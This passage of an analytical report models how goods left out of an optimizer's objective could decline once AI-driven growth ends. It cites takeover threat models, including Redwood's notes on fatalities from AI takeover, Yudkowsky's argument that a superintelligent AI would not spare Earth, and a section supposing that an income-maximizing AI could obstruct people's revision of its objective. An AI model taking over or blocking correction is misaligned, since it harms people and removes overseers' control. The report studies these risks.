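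*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews many such objections and argues that physical limits are "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth this century because the economy is still far from them. The table of dates supports the view that explosive growth could start this century, but not that it could last through the century. If energy use began growing at 30% a year in 2045, it would reach the limit for solar panels on land in about 2067 and the total sunlight striking Earth in about 2080 (arithmetic).

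## Whether omitted goods decline again once growth ends

If AI-driven growth can bring the economy to a ceiling within decades, goods that depended on that growth may start to decline soon afterwards. Call this the *return argument*, since the tradeoff that growth relaxed comes back. It has four premises:

1. While the budget grows, the omitted goods hold steady or increase.
2. Growth eventually slows or stops.
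3. The optimizer keeps pursuing the same incomplete objective.
4. Nothing outside the objective, such as a law, protects the omitted goods.

Even if all four are true, people might not end up worse off overall, since that also depends on the compactness condition in Theorem 2. The argument concerns only the omitted goods.

### When growth protects omitted goods

A system that optimizes completely at every moment, like the AI in Growiec and Prettner's model, keeps omitted goods at their minimum however large the budget is. Growth therefore does not protect these goods, and they cannot decline further when it ends.

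Growth can help omitted goods while optimization is still incomplete, as in the town that had moved only some of its resources away from health and quiet. It can also help when producing a measured good requires an omitted one. Sick workers earn less, so a system that maximized income would have a reason to keep workers fairly healthy. Horii and Ikefuji (2014), in *Environment and Growth*, describe such a link for air pollution. Dirty air makes workers less productive and shortens their lives, which gives parents less reason to pay for education. Firms with advanced technology are then reluctant to invest. They describe a "poverty-environment trap" in which people are too poor to afford cleaner technology and pollution keeps them poor.

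Automation would weaken this kind of protection. In the economy Binder models, machines do all the work, so dirty air would reduce output only if it damaged the machines. AI could therefore speed up growth while removing one of the reasons growth has been good for health.

### A race between growth and erosion

For goods without such protection, the outcome depends on how fast the budget grows and how fast the optimizer shifts resources. Let *g*(*t*) be the growth rate of the budget at time *t*. Let *r* be the *erosion rate*, the yearly rate at which the optimizer reduces the share of the budget that goes to omitted goods. The amount they receive then changes at the rate

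*g*(*t*) − *r* (illustration).

All rates in this model compound continuously, so they differ slightly from the yearly percentages in earlier tables.

In the town, the budget doubled while the share for health and quiet fell from 40% to 25%. If the budget grew 3% a year, this took 23 years and the erosion rate was about 2.03%. Health and quiet therefore gained about 1% a year, rising from 40 units to 50. Once growth stopped, they lost 2.03% a year, falling back to 40 units after 11 years and to 20 units about 45 years after growth ended.

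The town's growth stopped suddenly. If growth slows gradually, the decline starts when *g*(*t*) falls to *r*, while the budget is still rising. Suppose the budget follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which growth starts at *g*₀ and slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling the budget has used. The growth rate equals *r* when the budget reaches the fraction

1 − *r*/*g*₀

of its ceiling. With growth that starts at 30% and erosion of 3%, the decline begins at 90% of the ceiling. With growth that starts at 3% and erosion of 1%, it begins at 67%. If erosion is faster than growth from the outset, the omitted goods never rise at all.

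Omitted goods can decline even if expansion to other stars lets the budget grow without a ceiling. Under the cubic limit, the growth rate is 3/*t*, where *t* is years since departure, so it falls to the erosion rate *r* after 3/*r* years. In an illustration with 1% erosion, omitted goods would start to decline after 300 years and return to their year-100 level by about year 670, although the budget would by then be 300 times larger than in year 100 and still rising. The return argument therefore needs only a lasting slowdown in growth, which is easier to defend than a complete stop.

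### How long the gains would last

After *t* years, the omitted goods have changed by a factor equal to the growth in the budget multiplied by e^(−*rt*). If the budget can grow by a factor of *M* in all, they are back at their starting level when *M*e^(−*rt*) equals 1, which happens after

ln *M* / *r* years.

This formula does not include the growth rate. Growth only has to be faster than erosion, so that the budget reaches its ceiling before that date.

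In this example, the budget grows at a steady rate until it reaches a ceiling of 300 times its present size. Energy use would have to grow by that factor to reach Binder's figure for solar panels on all land. The erosion rate is 3%. The table shows the resources that go to omitted goods, as a multiple of their starting amount.

| Year (illustration) | Growth of 4% | Growth of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
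| 19 | 1.2 | 170 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 67 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 15 |
| 143 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 190 | 1 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The fast economy reaches its ceiling after 19 years and the slow one after 143, but omitted goods fall below their starting level at the same time in both. Until year 143, omitted goods do much better in the fast economy. Fast growth is therefore not harmful in itself in this model, but it starts the decline more than a century earlier and makes the fall from the peak much larger. People used to 170 times as much might consider the decline a serious loss long before year 190.

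The next table gives the number of years until omitted goods are back at their starting level.

| Total growth in the budget (illustration) | Erosion of 0.5% | Erosion of 1% | Erosion of 3% | Erosion of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 times (solar panels on all land) | 1,140 | 570 | 190 | 57 |
| 10 trillion times (roughly the Sun's whole output) | 5,990 | 2,990 | 1,000 | 300 |

At an erosion rate of 3% a year, a ceiling ten times higher adds only 77 years before the tradeoffs return, while tripling the erosion rate cuts the time to a third. The date of their return therefore depends more on how fast the optimizer shifts resources than on the height of the physical ceiling.

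AI could plausibly accelerate erosion as well as growth, which would bring the date forward. The same abilities that let a system design factories quickly would help it find land, labour or attention that could earn more elsewhere. If erosion rose from 1% to 10% as growth rose from 3% to 30%, omitted goods under the lower ceiling would return to their starting level after 57 years instead of 570.

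### Where a constant erosion rate could fail

No theorem supplies a constant erosion rate, and other ways of shifting resources give very different results.

| How the optimizer treats omitted goods (illustration) | While the budget grows | After growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts their share by a constant percentage each year | They rise if growth is faster than erosion | They fall |
| Takes new resources first, and existing ones when no new ones arrive | They stay level | They fall |
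| Takes new resources and never touches existing ones | They stay level | They stay level |
| Takes new resources and stops replacing what wears out | They fall | They fall at the same rate |
| Gives them a fixed share | They rise with the budget | They stay level |
| Optimizes completely from the start | They are at their minimum | They are at their minimum |

The argument that omitted goods decline again once growth ends works if the optimizer cuts their share steadily, or if it turns to existing resources only when new ones run out. The second case seems quite realistic, because building on empty land usually meets less resistance than demolishing a park. In the recommender example, the system likewise used up the spare resources before it took any from diversity and well-being.

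Omitted goods may also keep a fixed share of the budget. In Wang and Huang's model, an agent that has partly absorbed people's real goals keeps giving a small share of its effort to the neglected dimensions, however long it works. Even a very small share can keep omitted goods from falling below their starting level. If the town's budget stopped growing at 300 times its present size, the share for health and quiet would have to fall from 40% to below about 0.13% before they received less than they do now (arithmetic).

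Competition can also erode omitted goods, even without a single optimizer. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* argues that competition pushes people to give up whatever does not help them compete, and that spare resources hold this back for a while. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* calls him too pessimistic and suggests that a small change to his assumptions, such as making people 95% selfish instead of 100%, would be enough to change his conclusion.

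That small change helps more during growth than one might expect. As an illustration, suppose generous firms spend 5% of their profits on omitted goods and reinvest the rest, while their rivals reinvest everything and grow at 30% a year. The generous firms grow 1.5 percentage points more slowly, at 28.5%, so they shrink relative to their rivals, but the amount they give keeps rising. When growth ends, reinvestment no longer gives the rivals an advantage. The generous firms would then be in danger only if their rivals could take resources from them, for example by outbidding them for land. It therefore matters whether firms take more from each other in a stagnant economy than in a growing one.

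The economist Wim Naudé argues that a society without growth becomes zero-sum and bases its economy on redistribution instead of production. He makes this argument against the degrowth movement, which wants rich countries to produce less. If he is right, the erosion rate might rise just when growth no longer offsets it. But redistribution would not necessarily erode omitted goods, because groups that care about quiet or wild land could win some of the contests over who gets what.

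### Growth may already be slowing

The New Atlantis' *Must Growth Doom the Planet?* dismisses the claim that endless growth is impossible on a finite planet as little more than a tautology. This makes it easy to accept that growth ends, but it doesn't establish when, and a slowdown five billion years from now would not be a concern.

In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Magnus Vinding cites Lloyd's calculation that if computing power kept doubling every two years, a one-kilogram computer would reach its physical limits within 250 years. Krauss and Starkman calculate that no civilization could sustain such doubling for more than 600 years, even if it spread at the speed of light. Vinding concludes that growth must fall to near zero very soon on a cosmic timescale. He acknowledges that innovation has often overcome predicted limits, but replies that those predictions depended on guesses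 about food and raw materials, while his depends on well-tested physics. A civilization might last more than a trillion years, in which case nearly all of its history would come after rapid growth had ended.

Vinding also thinks that the growth rate may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in the mid-1960s, but by about 3% after three more doublings. Earlier in history, he writes, growth had always sped up over three doublings. He does not claim that a past peak is the most likely explanation, and AI could still push growth above its earlier peak.

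He does not discuss omitted goods, but the slowdown he describes would affect them. As an illustration, a good with an erosion rate of 4% would have gained 2% a year in the mid-1960s and would lose 1% a year now. Under an incomplete objective, an ordinary slowdown could therefore cause some goods to begin declining centuries before growth reaches any physical limit.

### Hanson's version of the return

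Robin Hanson makes a similar argument in Overcoming Bias' *This is the Dream Time*, with population growth in place of an optimizer. Income per person has risen only because total income has grown faster than population, which cannot continue forever with a limited number of atoms. He argues that groups that have many children will eventually grow faster than the economy and push incomes down to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it.

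In Hanson's argument, population growth corresponds to the erosion rate. Income per person falls when the economy grows more slowly than the population, at a rate equal to the difference. Hanson estimated that median income was about five times subsistence (quoted in a 2009 Econlib post). If the economy stopped growing and the population grew by 1% a year, median income would fall to subsistence in about 160 years (this report's calculation).

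In Hanson's account, wealth also protects beliefs and values, because people today are rich enough to live long and happily while acting on values that don't help them survive or reproduce. He calls the present a "dreamtime" for this reason, and expects behaviour to become well adapted again once growth is slow. He thinks good times encourage many of the things that an economic objective omits, such as art, leisure and charity. In *The End of Possibility*, on Overcoming Bias, he adds that wealth gives people options, so descendants who are much poorer may have fewer.

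Pessimism about long-run growth is compatible with speculation that the economy might soon double every few days, because such fast growth would use up the available resources sooner. An Econlib article calls it strange that the same person has made both forecasts.

Hanson expects people to lose wealth but remain "basically happy" near subsistence, and many would consider happiness more important than wealth.

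The weakest step in Hanson's argument is the claim that fast-growing groups will eventually dominate. Birth rates have fallen as countries have become richer, and he relies on exceptions such as the Hutterites and Mormons. For illustration, a group that made up 0.01% of humanity and grew by 3% a year would match an otherwise constant population in about 310 years, but only if its descendants kept having large families. A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubts that people would stay free to have children if this caused problems for those in charge. Hanson allows for this by making an exception for strong central controls, so population growth, like an incomplete objective, brings back fixed-budget tradeoffs only if nobody restrains it.

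### When the objective includes the environment

In Nancy Stokey's economic model, from *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998), the environment gets worse and then better as income grows, the opposite order to the return argument. This happens because pollution counts against the planner's objective. According to Brock and Taylor's *Economic Growth and the Environment* (2004), capital is scarce and the air is clean at first, so the planner spends nothing on pollution control and pollution rises in step with output. Once the air is dirty enough and extra capital is worth less, the planner starts spending on control, and pollution eventually falls.

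In the long run, emissions fall only if the value people place on additional consumption drops by more than 1% each time consumption rises by 1%. If it drops more slowly, even a planner who takes pollution into account lets emissions keep rising.

Pollution control also becomes more expensive in this model. If potential output is *F* and the planner spends a fraction θ of it on control, people have *F*(1 − θ) left and emissions are *F*(1 − θ)^β, where β is greater than 1. For illustration, suppose β is 3, the value Stokey used, and potential output grows a thousandfold. The planner has to spend 90% of potential output on control to keep emissions at their original level. People are still 100 times richer than before. A system whose objective omitted pollution would spend nothing on control, and emissions would rise a thousandfold.

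With Stokey's figures, pollution control lowers growth in income per person from 4% to about 1.6%. Brock and Taylor consider this effect far too large, since most estimates of the cost of US environmental rules are no more than 1–2% of GDP. When they set β at 50, to reflect the small part that pollution plays in production, growth falls only from 2% to 1.94%. They think improvements in control technology have kept the cost down.

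Such a planner may even choose to end growth. Horii and Ikefuji report that Stokey found sustained growth is not optimal in a version of the model where output is proportional to capital and technology never improves. According to Stokey, the prospect of growth depends on whether capital can keep earning a constant return as regulation gets stricter. In that version of the model, growth ends because people protect the environment, and its end does not threaten the environment.

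The end of growth can also help goods that production damages. In another of Brock and Taylor's models, the share of output spent on pollution control stays fixed, and emissions grow at the rate of total output growth minus the rate at which control technology improves. In their example, income per person grows by 1% a year, the population by 2% and control technology by 5%, so emissions fall by 2% a year. By the same formula, emissions would fall by 5% a year if income and population stopped growing while the technology kept improving. If the technology stopped improving too, emissions would stay level.

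The return argument is more convincing for goods that need resources from the budget, such as parks and medical care, than for clean air, which mainly needs less pollution. An optimizer with a fixed budget could still worsen air quality by moving resources into dirtier production.

### Protection that does not depend on the objective

Omitted attributes would not decline after growth ends if a system had to keep each of them at its present level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this restriction, any gain for a proxy objective that values the mentioned attributes correctly is also a gain in true utility. The proof doesn't depend on whether the budget is growing. They consider the rule hard to put into practice because a system would have to avoid affecting a large set of attributes that nobody has fully listed.

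Laws can protect the attributes that people do list. GDP has never included clean air, yet emissions of regulated pollutants in the United States have fallen for decades while the economy grew. Brock and Taylor find that emissions of three major pollutants per unit of output had fallen to a tenth of their 1940 level by 1998. This is good evidence that people can protect an omitted good once they have noticed and measured it, but weaker evidence for goods that are hard to measure. The pattern also doesn't hold for every pollutant. According to Horii and Ikefuji, many studies find no point at which emissions of carbon dioxide, whose effects are global, start to fall as economies grow. The evidence also doesn't show how much of a fixed budget such protection would need.

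### Revising the objective in time

People can also change the objective itself. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this as a review at regular intervals. At each review, people see what the system has done so far and keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off.

Reviews are not enough if the system can be arbitrarily wasteful, because between two reviews it might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one. In the worst case, people's best option would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, so all the resources it takes from omitted attributes go to mentioned ones.

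The remedy then works as follows:

1. Rank the attributes by sensitivity (extra utility per unit of cost).
2. Put the most sensitive ones into the objective and value them as people do, with the other attributes held at their present levels.
3. Let the system optimize for a short time. It moves resources from attributes that matter less at the margin to ones that matter more, so utility rises.
4. Rank the attributes again before the order changes, and repeat.

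The improvement is certain only close to the state in which people chose the objective, so the system must stay close to that state between reviews. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it must not change the world too quickly relative to the time people take to react. The guarantee ends when the last attribute in the objective and the next one in line are equally sensitive.

In the recommender example, a faster system can pass the point of maximum utility before people review it. Revenue and engagement are initially the more sensitive pair, so they are the right ones to mention first. Suppose the system raises each of them from 2 by one unit a year and people review it annually. After three years, utility reaches its maximum of 20 and people switch the system off. If the system works ten times as fast, it finishes raising them in about six months. At the first review, people find no diversity,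 no well-being and a utility of 14.1 (illustration).

Omitted goods could still recover in this model, because nothing prevents the system from moving resources back to them. This would mean making diversity and well-being the new objective and reviewing it more often. Many real losses are harder to undo, such as the extinction of a species or the break-up of a community, so a late revision would be enough only for goods that can still recover.

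Fast growth makes timely revision harder for another reason. Suppose people revise the objective every ten years. With erosion of 3% a year, the omitted share falls by 26% between revisions. With erosion of 30% a year, it falls by 95%. Yet if the budget doubled every year, the amount going to omitted goods would rise about 50-fold over those ten years, even with 30% erosion. As in the town, people looking at the totals would see no reason to revise the objective.

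After growth ends, the totals of omitted goods fall along with their shares, so the problem is easier to see. In the example with a ceiling of 300 times the present budget, about 170 years would pass between the end of 30% growth and the date when omitted goods fell below their starting level. A society that could still change its objectives would have many chances to do so in that time, so the return argument is much stronger if people lose that ability during the years of fast growth.

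### Goals that become fixed during fast growth

Vinding's Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives a reason to think omitted goods might decline again once growth ends. He suggests that small changes may matter most when growth is fastest, and compares civilization to an inflating balloon, where only the patterns on the surface during inflation become large. It also seems much harder to change a civilization that covers countless star systems than one on a single planet. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson similarly imagines that a few choices made in the present era could permanently change what later generations can do.

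Vinding calls this plausible but far from clear. Changes might matter more when absolute growth is largest, or in the distant past, when each person made up a larger fraction of humanity. The balloon analogy also omits people's ability to rewrite laws after a boom. It shows how an early mistake could spread, but whether the mistake lasts depends on who can correct it.

An AI system could obstruct correction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their remedy requires the system not to hinder people's ability to adjust its objective. A system whose only objective was income might have a reason to hinder them, because a new objective that included quiet would reduce income. Competition between countries could also prevent correction, even if the AI didn't resist it. If Binder is right that restraint is unstable, a government might refuse to add quiet to its objective for fear of falling behind.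 That pressure could ease once no country could grow, although rivals might still compete for military strength.

Distance would slow corrections. If an AI system works near a star 1,000 light years away, people on Earth see what it does 1,000 years later, and their reply takes another 1,000 years to arrive. At an illustrative erosion rate of 1% a year, the omitted share there would fall by a factor of almost 500 million over those 2,000 years. People living near that star could respond much sooner, so the problem is worst for settlements that contain only machines.

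Fixed goals can be complete. If people wrote strong protection for health, quiet and wild land into the objective before growth took off, and nobody could remove it later, those goods would be safer after growth ended than under goals that could still change. But people might fix the objective while growth still made the tradeoffs hard to see, before they had learned which omitted goods they would miss.

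## How much of the final budget the omitted goods would need

A shrinking share of the budget harms omitted goods only if it becomes too small to sustain them. If a civilization used the Sun's entire output, a tiny fraction of it might preserve nearly everything people now value on Earth, and the ceiling would hardly matter. But some goods, such as land, have always been scarce, and growth elsewhere doesn't produce more of them.

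### The price of Earth's sunlight

Earth intercepts the sunlight that falls on its disc, which has an area of π*r*², where *r* is Earth's radius. By the time sunlight has travelled Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². Earth's share is therefore

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r*/2*d*)².

Given its radius of 6,371 kilometres and its distance of 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or less than half a billionth. The same fraction of a $50,000 annual income is about two thousandths of a cent. An economy growing at 2.3% a year would make up a loss of that fraction in about 0.6 seconds.

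| What people keep (arithmetic) | Power, TW | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Food energy for 8 billion people, at 100 watts each | 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Present energy use | 19 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight that strikes Earth | 173,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) similarly estimates that sparing Earth from catastrophic industrial damage would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. Keeping people alive would take less, and keeping only digital copies of their minds would take less still. An AI with a very slight concern for people might therefore boil the oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

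These figures assume that the optimizer wants the Sun's light. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) instead treats the Sun as a store of matter for building computers, since it contains most of the mass within four light years. If an optimizer took the Sun apart, a gap in a Dyson swarm would not help Earth. Fusion-powered lamps could replace Earth's sunlight for a billion years using about four trillionths of the Sun's mass (illustration). People who wanted the Sun itself would not accept this, though people who only wanted daylight might.

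The omitted goods also may not keep receiving the share of the budget they need, even if it is small. As an illustration, a share in the erosion model that started at 40% and shrank by 3% a year would be too small to supply Earth's sunlight after about 690 years, even if the economy were using the Sun's whole output by then.

### Abundance as a reason to share

In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that the prospect of a thousandfold increase in resources would make fighting over them look foolish. He assumes that utility rises with the logarithm of resources, so each doubling adds the same amount of utility. Suppose two countries each hold half the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and one country takes 90% of it, the other is left with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, the same split still makes the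 other country 200 times richer.

The risk of conflict strengthens the argument. Suppose a country can either have an equal split for certain or try to take 90% and risk a conflict that leaves it with only what it started with. The table shows how likely the conflict has to be before the equal split is the better choice.

| Growth in total resources (illustration) | Utility rises with the logarithm of resources | Utility rises in proportion to resources |
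|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 59% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 8% | 44% |
| 1 trillion times | 2% | 44% |

Under Drexler's assumption, abundance makes even a small risk of conflict a good reason to share. Abundance gives a country much less reason to share if it values its thousandth galaxy as much as its first.

The parties also have to anticipate the whole expansion. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2024 article with the same title as the talk, notes that a series of small decisions differs from one decision about a transformative change. If the two countries bargained again each year while resources grew by 30%, the probability of conflict would have to be 69% to make a grab unattractive (illustration). Drexler's argument also concerns parties that can fight back, which a forest can't do, so a forest benefits only if one of the parties cares about it.

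Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term future, makes a related argument about space. He imagines one civilization that wants to fill star systems with happy lives and another, the "Locusts", that wants only to expand as fast as possible. Both civilizations' probes would need large stores of technical data anyway. Adding instructions to create good lives later might increase that data by a billionth and slow the probes by a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, the first civilization would be a hundredth of a light year behind. It could expand at nearly full speed and start creating good lives only after reaching the farthest galaxies available.

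Shulman relies on the affectable universe being finite. If it were infinite, even a trillionth would eventually let the Locusts surround their rivals and take almost everything. His plan also requires great patience, though he thinks engineers could build patience into a probe more easily than find it in a person.

Joe Carlsmith discusses the same problem in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025). He thinks its hardest version is that good values may be inherently disadvantaged in competition with locust-like ones. For example, if attackers could easily capture settled star systems, a civilization that stopped to create good lives might have to spend much of its budget on defence. Shulman's estimate covers the race to new galaxies but not the resources needed to keep them afterwards.

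Postponement works only for goods that people can create later. A civilization can wait a billion years to build happy cities around distant stars, but it can't save a rainforest it has already cleared.

### A low cost is not a motive

In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the solar system's size is no reason to expect a superintelligent AI to spare Earth. He compares Earth's sunlight to $77 of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it. Similarly, an AI would lose little energy by leaving a gap in its Dyson swarm for Earth, but it would have no reason to do so unless it cared about people.

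The proof of Theorem 1 relies on the same point, since it works however small the gain to the optimizer is.

Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that people could always pay for their sunlight. Under the law of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But that gain is relative to not trading, and one party could gain more by taking the other's resources. As an illustration, suppose people can turn Earth's sunlight into goods worth 1 unit to an AI that could produce 100 units from the same light. The AI gains more by taking the sunlight than by trading for the goods.

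A critic in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay replied that an AI can also lose resources by taking things, because people may fight back. In the example, trade would be better for the AI if it lost more than 99 units in a fight. Yudkowsky's defenders expect advanced technology to reduce that loss to almost nothing. Whether trade is better for the AI therefore depends on how powerful people still are when it chooses, not on the size of the solar system.

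Other readers pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already have. One compared them to a founder whose company earned $77 a year before Arnault seized it and made it enormously profitable. The founder now asks for the same $77 a year as a pension. This is a much more sympathetic request, but the AI in Yudkowsky's argument has no sympathy.

Paul Christiano thinks AI systems might care slightly about existing people, much as humans care a little about weaker creatures. Nate Soares doubts this, arguing in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that making a highly capable AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, adds that creatures with many of our desires could still cause a catastrophe if they lacked one crucial desire.

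How much concern is enough depends on how the AI weighs it. Suppose an AI values sunlight in proportion to how much it uses, with the Sun's whole output worth 1, and values preserving Earth at *w*. It leaves Earth its sunlight only if *w* is more than 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If *w* is a trillionth, the AI cares about Earth but takes the sunlight anyway (illustration). But in the square-root example based on Wang and Huang's model, the first bit of effort on a neglected good is extremely productive. An agent that gave the good only 0.002% of its proper weight would devote 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its effort to it (illustration).

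An AI's slight concern may also be for the wrong thing. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of human kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth of our less pleasant preferences, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering. With a solar-scale budget, acting on cruelty would take as small a share of the resources as acting on kindness.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a reply posted after Redwood Research published its notes, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He thinks rapid industrialization is unlikely to kill people as a side effect, because they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost instantly. If he is right, people's remaining power matters more for Earth than a small difference in how much an AI cares.

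### Values with a limit and values without one

A value is *satiable* if a finite amount of resources satisfies it completely, and *insatiable* if more resources always satisfy it further. Keeping Earth habitable is satiable, while creating as many happy lives as possible is insatiable.

Suppose a satiable value needs 40 units of resources. A budget of 100 units would leave 60% for everything else, while a budget of a million would leave 99.996%. Two satiable values stop competing once the budget covers both, so a large enough final budget can end their conflict permanently, even though growth has stopped.

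With two insatiable values, let *x* be the resources that serve one and *y* those that serve the other. If no resource serves both, then

*x* + *y* = *R*,

where *R* is the total budget. While *R* grows, *x* and *y* can both rise. Once *R* is fixed, any increase in *x* requires an equal decrease in *y*, whether *R* is a hundred units or the output of a galaxy. The end of growth therefore makes conflict between these values unavoidable, however rich everyone has become.

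Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines how far trade could help. In one example, one group wants a pleasant, recognizably human future in the Milky Way, and another wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the second. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, since the Milky Way is a tiny part of the affectable universe.

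Trade can also help when the same resources serve two values at once, for example in a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of resources spent this way provides 0.8 units of each good. A budget of 100 then provides 80 units of both, instead of the 50 of each that an even split would provide. But because the budget is fixed, getting more than 80 units of bliss requires converting some of the shared resources to producing bliss alone, and each unit converted adds 0.2 units of bliss and removes 0.8 units of wisdom.

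Forethought expects few such compromises between insatiable values, because the best way to satisfy each one is probably very specific. Compromise may be no easier between values that seem similar. For example, two people devoted to different gods might gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with an environmentalist.

Forethought argues that as people become wealthier, more of their money goes to the wants that are slowest to fade. These may be selfish, such as a desire to collect galaxies or to build ever more shrines to oneself, so the rich may not run out of selfish wants and spend the rest generously. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. This is only weak evidence about people with far greater wealth, but it gives little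 reason to expect generosity to grow with wealth.

A satiable value is also vulnerable to threats. Forethought warns that people who don't care about something can threaten to harm it to extract resources from those who do. Preserving Earth might take less than a billionth of the budget, but people who loved it could be forced to give up far more to protect it. They might lose most of their resources even if nobody ever carried out the threat.

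The timing of an agreement also matters. Forethought notes that people who bargained today might be content with goods they would soon have enough of. Once they were very rich, their remaining wants could be insatiable and much harder to meet. This fits Drexler's point that people need to recognize the coming abundance before they divide it. If they wait until physical limits make the conflict obvious, they could be bargaining when it is hardest to resolve.

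Limited resources might fully satisfy an AI's objective. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving AI systems what they want when this takes little, but warns that systems vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work. A limited objective therefore reduces the amount an AI needs but does not ensure that it leaves the rest alone.

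### Goods that only Earth can supply

The supply of land on Earth is essentially fixed, as is the amount of heat Earth can radiate at a given temperature, so a larger economy does not create more of either. Wild nature and a view of the stars also depend on particular places. The fixed-budget tradeoff has always applied to these goods.

By Binder's figures, supplying today's energy from solar panels would take about a three-hundredth of the world's land, an area roughly the size of Spain. After only about eight doublings of energy use, to 6,000 TW, the panels would cover all the world's land.

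| Doublings in energy use (arithmetic) | Power, TW | Share of land under panels | Years at 2.3% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 320 | 5% | 122 | 11 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 21% | 183 | 16 |
| 7 | 2,560 | 43% | 213 | 18 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 85% | 244 | 21 |

After four doublings, 95% of the land is still free of panels, so people might see no serious conflict between energy and nature. After four more, little free land is left. At 30% annual growth, those last four doublings take less than 11 years, which is a short time to change a law or move a city.

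Solar panels would compete with other land uses before they covered all land. Farms and pasture already occupy more than a third of the world's land. If they kept a third, panels would fill the rest after about 7.6 doublings, leaving no room for towns or forests (illustration). Putting panels on roofs and at sea would reduce the land needed. Nuclear power would need much less land, but its waste heat would reach the 6 K threshold before power use doubled from 6,000 TW.

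Drexler is more optimistic about the environment, arguing that people could use cheap, abundant energy to remove carbon from the air and shrink industry's footprint, so wealth could grow while environmental damage declined. Expansion into space could also reduce the need to use land on Earth for energy, although it can't increase the supply of that land. If solar panels on land supply all the energy, sparing half the land gives up half the potential energy budget. For illustration, if orbital power raised the total to ten times what the land could supply, sparing half the land would give up 5% of the total, and at a thousand times it would give up 0.05%.

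Wild land is therefore most at risk before the economy has moved into space, when protecting Earth takes a large part of the budget. An optimizer could avoid the conflict by expanding more slowly, and how much it would lose depends on its patience. A system that cared only about the distant future could easily wait, since by Ord's figures a year's delay loses almost none of the galaxies within reach. A government racing a rival might feel unable to, because in an economy growing at 30% a year, a one-year pause leaves the budget 23% smaller at every date until it reaches a ceiling (arithmetic).

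More wealth also wouldn't resolve disagreements about what to do with a particular place. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses a conflict between deep ecologists and animal welfarists as an example of competing values. A deep ecologist might want to leave a forest alone, while an animal welfarist might want to reduce the suffering in it. Even if each built a separate habitat in orbit to try out their ideas, they would still disagree about what should happen to the original forest.

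Growth beyond Earth could even damage some of these goods. About 9,000 stars are bright enough to see without a telescope. If a civilization enclosed these stars in collectors, they would disappear from the night sky. Sparing them would mean giving up fewer than one in ten million of the galaxy's stars, though a larger share of its starlight, because most of them are much brighter than average (arithmetic). As with Earth's sunlight, leaving them alone would take little of the budget, but an optimizer whose goal didn't include the view would have no reason to do so.

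Protecting land would not have to delay growth. If a law reserved half the world's land, an economy that depended on solar panels would reach its land limit one doubling sooner, or 2.6 years sooner at 30% growth (arithmetic). But until the economy could get power elsewhere, the law would halve its potential energy supply, so pressure to repeal it would be greatest then.
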